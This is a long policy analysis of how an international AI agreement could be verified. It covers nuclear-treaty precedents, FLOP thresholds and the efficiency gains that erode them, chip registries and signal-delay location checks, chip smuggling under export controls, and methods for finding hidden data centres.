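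The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The agency's precise goals for declared plutonium did not help inspectors find undeclared plants. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if it set strict numerical goals for registered data centres and none for hidden ones.

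After Iraq, governments gave the inspectors much stronger powers. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear systems followed a weaker one, and recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that has the legal authority to close its gaps quickly. This is good advice if the gaps become visible before a violator uses them, but in Iraq they became visible only after a war.

### Three inspections or seven

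Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year. The United States, which had earlier wanted 20, asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

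An invented example shows what the four extra visits might have achieved. Suppose that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits a 55 per cent chance. But if better seismographs cut the list to 20, still including all five tests, three visits would have a 60 per cent chance. Investing in better seismographs could therefore have improved detection more than the four extra visits Washington wanted.

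How much inspection is enough also depends on which violation a government fears. If there was a single secret test among 50 tremors, inspectors would find it 6 per cent of the time with three visits and 14 per cent with seven. A government worried about one test would have found both offers poor, but it might have accepted either if it feared only a long series of tests.

Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that monitoring technology alone never determines how much verification is adequate. In Daley's account of her argument, technical evidence limits the range of plausible standards, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has costs. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, no government could reasonably demand a 95 per cent chance of detecting a three-day training run through monthly inspections,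 since only about one such run in ten would coincide with an inspection.

People who have already made up their minds can use real uncertainty to justify their position. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. The science by itself did not support either side's standard for accepting a test ban. Opponents assumed conditions that favoured the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to refuse, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a state that was caught.

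Daley expects the same argument over compute, with every imaginable method of evasion presented as proof that the agreement is worthless. He suggests that the parties agree in advance which methods to test, disclose who pays for the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and report the results with margins of error. Governments would still disagree about how much risk to accept, but they would have less room to argue about how large that risk is.

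### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger verification?

If governments set verification standards mainly by how dangerous a weapon is, treaties on the most dangerous weapons would have the strictest checks. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tested this idea at Uppsala University in 2026, using data on 31 arms-control agreements. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features, including how many checks it contains, how much inspectors may see and whether inspections happen automatically.

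Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than treaties on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, because its members never agreed on an inspection system. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory to take photographs, scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons. The three highest scores, between 54 and 59, went to treaties between Washington and Moscow. Wan and colleagues think that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The two superpowers were evenly matched, so each had a reason to demand strict checks and the power to insist on them.

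The scores describe what treaties provide for rather than the chance of catching a violation, and they depend on weights the researchers chose. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17, although it lets its leading members inspect any station at any time. Even so, the result is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, which are also closely matched. Wan and colleagues are more cautious, and expect AI agreements to rely on reporting and on inspections triggered by particular events, because deep access to AI systems and training data would be much harder to obtain.

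### What the proposed thresholds demand

For AI training, the nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is a number of FLOP. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 10,000 H100s together do 4 × 10¹⁸. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same chips about three days. The table gives times for other run and cluster sizes.

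| Size of run (FLOP) | On 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

The verifier has less time than this, because the other state needs some of it to respond. If a response takes two months, the verifier has to detect a 289-day run by day 229, and it cannot stop a 29-day run. A short run also faces fewer checks, so each check has to be more likely to catch it.

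Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed bans. The strictest is in MIRI's draft treaty, presented in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. *Building the Pause Button* would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but would require a licence above 10²⁵.

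A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP is the easiest of these to verify. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips. That many H100s would need nearly five months and about 200 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. The licence threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is harder to verify, because 10,000 H100s could pass it in a month. When a proposal has two thresholds, the lower one determines how good the checks have to be.

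A verifier has little hope of catching a 10²⁴ FLOP training run while it is happening. The MIRI draft therefore also regulates the chips, forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. To finish a banned run sooner, a violator would have to assemble a larger cluster, which would itself be a violation even before training began. The verifier might then have months or years to find the cluster instead of days to find the run.

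The drawback is that the verifier has to look for much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that existing methods can mostly find undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times the limit in the draft.

Limits on computing speed can also give inspectors more time. *Keep the Future Human* would cap clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second, and at that speed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes at least 116 days. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10¹⁹, so the same run would take more than three years. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the equipment, even when the chips were idle.

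Any limit on single training runs also has to define what counts as one run. A state could spread a run over several companies or countries, or train a model in stages that each fall below the threshold. The MIRI draft partly addresses staged training with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in three days, so the verifier would again need to know where the chips are.

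### Why a fixed threshold decays

A given weight of plutonium is no more explosive now than it was in the 1970s, so the IAEA has had little reason to change its significant quantities. A FLOP threshold is less stable, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this software progress and includes both better algorithms and better data. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it has fallen from C to

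C / gᵗ

Estimates of g vary widely. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Progress at the frontier may be faster, because the largest run used only 10¹⁹ FLOP and leading companies have unpublished methods. Aigazine's *AI training compute efficiency is growing up to 10x per year* reports two higher estimates from 2025, one of 3 to 8 times a year and another of about 10 times a year, with a wide margin of error.

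The next table starts with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement begins, and shows what it would take two years later.

| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after two years | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 289 days |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 80 days |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ | 3 days |

If the parties leave the threshold at 10²⁶, they will no longer be warned about the models that worried them, but if they lower it to keep up, they will have to detect shorter runs on smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten add that faster chips and methods for training over slow connections make even an unchanged threshold harder to enforce, because the same run can fit into a smaller building or be spread across many.

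A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses important models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had earlier supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. Under a reference agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the United States would not have had to declare most of those training runs to China.

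In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Some plans assume that only large, monitored clusters can use the latest algorithms, and backslashN suspects that this may soon be false, or may be already. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The reply is fair, but a warning system that covers only the largest models would still miss a great deal.

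Other evidence from late 2026 suggests that progress has sped up, though this evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well its models predict the next fragment of text in a sample of the company's own code. The models are tested after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from a huge quantity of text. Engineers call the score loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent for the correct fragment. A later model that scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

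Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures with a colleague for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. According to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

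A company can lower its models' loss by using more chips or better methods, but only better methods weaken a threshold, so thresholds are not necessarily decaying seven times as fast. OpenAI credits its acceleration mostly to long-term investment in both research and computing power. Techkoll also reports that two indexes of what models can do show no matching jump.

The loss data are better evidence that the pace can change suddenly. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably produce many pretraining improvements in quick succession as soon as 2027. An agreement that lowered its threshold on a fixed timetable could then fall behind within months. If efficiency grows threefold a year, an annual review would keep the threshold within a factor of three of its original meaning. If it grows tenfold a year, the parties would need to review the threshold about every six months to keep it that close.

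Few treaties allow changes that quickly. The MIRI draft gives control to a small council, initially only the United States and China, partly so that the rules can be amended fast. It also bans research that would make training more efficient, in order to slow the decay. Scher and colleagues would check this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. However, checking what researchers are thinking about is harder than counting chips, and someone who remembers a useful algorithm can take it abroad.

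The parties could instead start with a threshold well below the level that worries them. If dangerous capabilities took 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement began, a threshold of 10²⁴ would still cover them four years later if the compute required fell by a factor of three each year, or two years later if it fell by a factor of ten. In the meantime, the verifier would have to monitor many runs that posed no danger.

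### A warning sign rather than a measure of capability

Critics' deeper objection to compute thresholds is that training accounts for a shrinking share of what AI systems can do. OpenAI accepts that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capability. A state could train a model just below the threshold and then use all its chips to run thousands of copies that reasoned for days.

Later stages of training also complicate matters. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability, and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. An agreement that counted only pretraining would have missed that gain. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, so drafters can address this by counting all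 the computation that goes into a model.

OpenAI has proposed that companies instead agree on limits based partly on loss, and promise not to pass each one until they are better at monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. As IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* explains, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on the capability index, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan prefers a mix of measures, including tests of finished models and outside auditors working inside the companies.

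These measures might suit companies that cooperate, but they cannot reveal a secret run, because the verifier would need the model to test it. Comparing scores is also difficult. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could compare one of its models with OpenAI's because OpenAI lent it the test data and both companies split text into tokens in the same way. Capability tests would be more useful for deciding when to lower a compute threshold. If a declared model reached a worrying level of capability with a tenth of the expected computation, both states would know that the threshold was out of date.

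Daley defends training compute on narrower grounds, as a warning sign that governments can feasibly monitor for now. A large run needs chips, power and coordination, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished, when a response can still make a difference. He expects governments to change what they monitor as the technology develops. Heavy use of inference also needs many chips, so an agreement that required states to declare their chips would give some warning of that too, even if it didn't show how capable the models were.

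This defence holds only while dangerous capabilities require a large cluster. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10,000 H100s 289 days. Once better methods reduce the compute needed to 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 H100s can do the job in the same time, and they would fit in a shipping container.

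## Counting chips and finding hidden data centres

A hundred H100s in a shipping container are very hard to find, so it is better not to lose track of them. New AI chips come from a few factories and pass through a short chain of companies before anyone can train a model on them. Tracking them is ordinary stock control, except that the chips' owner may be the one trying to hide them.

### From the factory to the data centre

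A verifier could count AI chips at several bottlenecks in their supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record nearly every frontier chip as it was made.

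China also makes its own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, so an agreement with China would need inspectors in Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. If better algorithms made simpler chips dangerous, a secret factory would become more feasible, though it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

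Once chips leave the factory, the verifier needs a registry that lists every chip, who holds it and where it is. Each chip gets a unique identifier, and each company that handles it reports when it arrives and when it leaves. Suppose a packaging plant reports sending 50,000 chips to a server maker, which reports receiving 49,600. The verifier then knows that 400 chips went missing between those two companies, and knows from their identifiers which ones to look for.

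Printed serial numbers are a weak identifier because anyone can copy a sticker, as the men in the Super Micro case allegedly did. A secret key stored inside the chip is much better. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature without learning the key. A replica server with no working chips could not produce a valid signature. The H100 already has such a key for confidential computing.

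The registry also has to record how chips leave service. Otherwise, a violator could report working chips as broken and move them to a hidden site. Inspectors can prevent this by collecting broken chips or watching the owner destroy them.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The same exchange of messages can show roughly where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. If a reply arrives t seconds after the verifier's server sent its random number, the chip is at most

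d = 300,000 × t / 2 kilometres

away. The division by two is there because the signal makes a return trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually much closer than this.

Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in the city gets a signed reply from one of them in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server, which rules out China, well over 1,500 km away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 km, and the chip could be in Malaysia on a slow network or in southern China. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it is a reason to test again, perhaps from other servers.

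A violator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. To make a distant chip seem close, the violator would have to extract the chip's key, take over the verifier's server or deceive the verifier about where the server is. The method therefore depends on secure chips and secure servers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call location tracking relatively straightforward but think current chips probably cannot resist tampering. Satellite navigation does not solve the problem, because its signals can also be faked.

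Locating chips by signal delay works better for export controls than for an agreement between two states that both own chips legally. Exporters mostly need to know which country a chip is in. A verifier checking China's declared chips would need to know which building they were in, and a hidden site might be only 50 km from a declared one. Light in fibre travels that distance and back in half a millisecond, and ordinary network delays can be longer than that, which could hide the difference. Putting a trusted server inside the declared data centre would help, provided the chips responded in a short and predictable time.

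A stolen chip can also send no signal. Legitimately owned chips break, lose their connections and sit in storage too, so a missing signal is weak evidence of theft, and someone has to check in person.

### Counting a sample

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips on the registry are missing, each chip they pick at random has a 99 per cent chance of being present. With n chips, the chance of finding at least one gap is the same sum as for repeated checks:

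1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 95 per cent when n is about 298. The number is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with a million.

One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 289 days, so the verifier cares about how many chips are missing rather than what share. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that m chips are missing from a stock of N, inspectors have to check about 3N/m chips. If 1,000 are missing, inspectors need 298 checks in a stock of 100,000, about 3,000 in a stock of a million and about 30,000 in a stock of ten million. Even 30,000 checks would be feasible if most were electronic.

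Even compliant sites make clerical errors. If these affect one record in 1,000, inspectors who sample 298 chips will find at least one apparently missing at a compliant site 26 per cent of the time. They can reduce these false alarms by checking more chips and tolerating a few missing ones. If they check 1,000 chips and report a violation only when five or more are missing, they will catch a 1 per cent diversion 97 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse a compliant site less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

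These figures hold only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves, the operator has no time to bring in chips from elsewhere, no chip can respond in place of another, and the chips are on the list.

### What export controls have shown

People have evaded American controls on chip sales to China on a large scale. The Super Micro case, which prosecutors brought in March 2026, allegedly involved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In a November 2025 case, prosecutors alleged that chips had gone through Thailand and Malaysia. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

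At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, eight deals of $100 million each would buy about 25,000 chips. Together in one place, those chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four months. The chips probably went to many buyers, and part of the money would have paid for servers and middlemen. Still, the known cases alone are large enough to matter under the reference agreement, and the amount of undetected smuggling is unknown.

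The evaders may also have government help. HotNews.ro's *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, relaying reporting by The New York Times, describes a secret campaign by China's Ministry of State Security to help Chinese companies obtain restricted chips. The minister reportedly has a special team for what he calls "counter-blockade" work. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reported that American officials had also worked in secret, following shipments to see whether they ended up in China.

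Investigators have been slow to act on their suspicions. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Global News, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents checked its premises with the Singapore police. In November 2026, the Treasury Secretary was still complaining that Commerce was late in restricting exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

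Nvidia's decision cut off its supply of new chips to Megaspeed, but the chips Megaspeed already had remained in use or unaccounted for. In the seventeen months between the site checks and the row in Washington, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and most of another.

#### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring more checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters use some mechanism to verify the location of advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the bill needed, agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law soon.

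Industry statements conflict on whether the checks are possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Neither the association nor Nvidia was discussing whether tracking could withstand a government trying to defeat it, which is a harder test.

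The bill may not lead to much tracking. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. It accepts some existing business practices as security mechanisms and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the main requirement.

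Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the same version treats location signals and site inspections as alternatives, and that it calls for "periodic" inspections when it should call for random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the second objection follows from the inspection games described earlier, because a company that knows when auditors are coming can have the right number of servers there that day.

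#### Chips for rent

A violator does not have to possess a chip to train a model on it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, where an inspector would find every chip in its place. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that before November 2026, the Commerce Department's guidance was that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because nothing was shipped to the customer.

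The department's 16 November rule covers this kind of access. Suppliers now need a licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

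Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. Suppliers have to ask data centres whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control those customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign. The supplier also cannot claim ignorance of something it knew was very likely, because the export rules count that awareness as "knowledge".

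The limit is fairly strict, since 750 H100s at the usual efficiency would need more than a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit covers "linked data centers" that share computing work as well as single sites, so a customer cannot avoid it by dividing a job between two halls of the same company. The customer could still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated providers.

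In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could probably detect developers who split or alter their computing jobs to avoid regulation. But each provider sees only the jobs run on its own service. To catch a developer who used several providers, the providers would have to share records with each other or with a regulator.

#### What this means for deterrence

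The condition for deterrence helps to explain why smuggling continues. A company that buys smuggled chips gets the gain, G, while the smuggler risks prison. If investigators uncover the deal, the buyer's loss, L, may be little more than that supply route. Once the chips have reached China, American officials cannot take them back, so k is close to 1. With k at 1 and L smaller than G, no probability of detection deters the buyer unless evasion is very expensive.

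Export controls put pressure on buyers mainly by making them rely on smuggled chips, which arrive late and in odd lots, and by making them pay smugglers for the risk. Middlemen have more to lose than buyers, and better checks could deter them. For example, if warehouse inspectors tested chips electronically, replicas would no longer pass inspection.

A treaty would differ from American export controls because both states would have accepted the rules and would lose something if the agreement collapsed. China has never agreed to the export controls and openly opposes them, so smuggling is poor evidence that it would cheat on a treaty. Smuggling is better evidence of what a determined buyer can do when the checks consist of paperwork and occasional visits. It also shows that a verifier may have good grounds for suspicion for a year or more before its government acts.

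### Chips that are not on the list

A registry that starts today would miss the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to show how many that could be. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown parties.

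Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is still high, since a million H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Nobody suggests that the missing chips are all in one place, and many are probably in universities and small companies that Epoch AI had no reason to investigate.

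A verifier may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold only about 15 per cent of the world total. It concentrates on large sites and uses public sources, so a verifier with sales records and both states' declarations should do much better. But the records would have to be 99.95 per cent complete to leave fewer than 10,000 of 20.2 million chips unexplained.

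Two of Koopmanschap and Barten's three sub-problems have a crude last resort. If tracking new chips fails, the parties can stop production at the factories, and if monitoring known chips fails, they can cut the power to a data centre. Detecting hidden capacity has no such fallback, because the parties can't shut down a site they haven't found. It succeeds only if they find every hidden site above the threshold.

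### What a satellite can see

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually sits outdoors. Epoch AI looks for this cooling equipment in satellite images, along with backup generators and electrical substations. Images taken over time also show when builders cleared the land, put on the roofs and finished construction.

A data centre's cooling equipment depends on its size. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several would be unusual.

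Koopmanschap and Barten expect an operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 MW, to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings also use. Higher-resolution imagery does not help much in identifying a data centre that has no unusual visible features.

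The 10 MW figure comes largely from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else, and tested it on known sites. It identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single piece of open research and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

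As chips become more efficient, a data centre small enough to escape detection can hold more computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies its computers with 237 MW, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents and supply 395 MW, or less than half a kilowatt for each. At that efficiency, a site just under 10 MW could hold more than 20,000 H100-equivalents. A verifier able to find every site above 10 MW could therefore miss clusters twice as powerful as those it could miss before.

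Scher and Thiergart think that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says of its own work that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. It also warns that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

### Sites that somebody has tried to hide

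All of this assumes that the operator is not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a state is concealing its sites, nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They describe this estimate as highly uncertain because there is little public research on concealment. A site with 100,000 would still be difficult to hide, since it needs on the order of 100 MW and a large workforce.

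Hiding a data centre underwater can be more expensive than it first appears. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be the main problem, because large clusters constantly need people to reseat connectors and replace failed parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half-hour. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but its programme would be slower and more expensive.

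Heat from a finished data centre on the seabed would rarely show at the surface, and underwater microphones would be only slightly better at detecting it. Its construction would be much easier to notice, because the state would need steel pressure vessels from a shipyard and a cable-laying ship. Only about 60 such ships exist, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or one disguised as ordinary industry.

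Data centres on land are probably also easier to detect during construction, because builders, cranes, transformers and deliveries are hard to hide. A finished building may go unnoticed for years. A verifier that keeps old satellite images can check them for signs of construction when a tip arrives. But this helps less if a state built the site before anyone was looking, or moved the chips into an existing factory.

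### Electricity, suppliers and people

Other methods can pick up sites that satellites miss. Each of them has a different blind spot.

| Method | What it can reveal | Where it weakens | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Cooling equipment, substations and construction | Below about 10 MW, or at disguised and underground sites | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | The same sites | The state that controls the airspace |
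| Electricity records | Heavy demand that hardly varies between day and night | Among other steady users, or where a site generates its own power | Electricity companies |
| Vibration and sound sensors | Cooling machinery, even underground | Far from the site, or where the operator dampens vibration | Someone with access nearby |
| Suppliers' records | Purchases of chips, cooling equipment and other parts | Small orders and false buyers | Suppliers |
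| Whistleblowers and intelligence | What a site is for and who runs it | Small, loyal and closely watched teams | Insiders |

Data centres use almost as much electricity at night as during the day, which distinguishes them from shops and offices but not from smelters, paper mills, chip factories or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Electricity records are most useful alongside satellite images, because together they can reveal a building that looks like a warehouse but uses as much power as a small town.

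The number of possible sites grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If inspectors could visit 100 sites a year and had no information about which to choose, their chance of reaching a particular site that year would be one in ten among 1,000 candidates and one in 300 among 30,000. They would also have to consider buildings that do not look like data centres.

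Suppliers can help to shorten the list. Baker and colleagues note that a data centre contains many specialised parts besides AI chips, and that public statements and private records from the companies that sell these parts could reveal a hidden project. They also suggest inspecting declared data centres for hidden rooms. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a rough, untested proposal on the LessWrong forum, would combine many such clues, using an approach modelled on the way banks look for money laundering.

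Of the sources in the table, only insiders can easily say what the chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure and anonymous channels for people who want to report secret projects. It also suggests that agencies search financial data for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and interview researchers and people close to them. A state can begin some of this without its rival's consent. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing.

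Financial rewards might bring more people forward. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information on chip smuggling. The bill would also protect employees from dismissal and require the Commerce Department to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

This would work less well against a government programme. The government would not be paying a fine, and an engineer who exposed the programme could face prison for treason. An agreement could offer informants and their families a reward and a new home abroad, but a cheating state would try hard to keep them from leaving. Defections do happen, but a verifier cannot control when they happen or reliably estimate how likely they are.

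### Why count chips before searching for buildings

The case for putting most of the effort into tracking chips is that lowering the threshold makes hidden data centres harder to find but does not make tracked chips harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a registry works in much the same way whether the rule concerns 100,000 chips or 100, although thefts in transit become more serious when a violator needs fewer chips.

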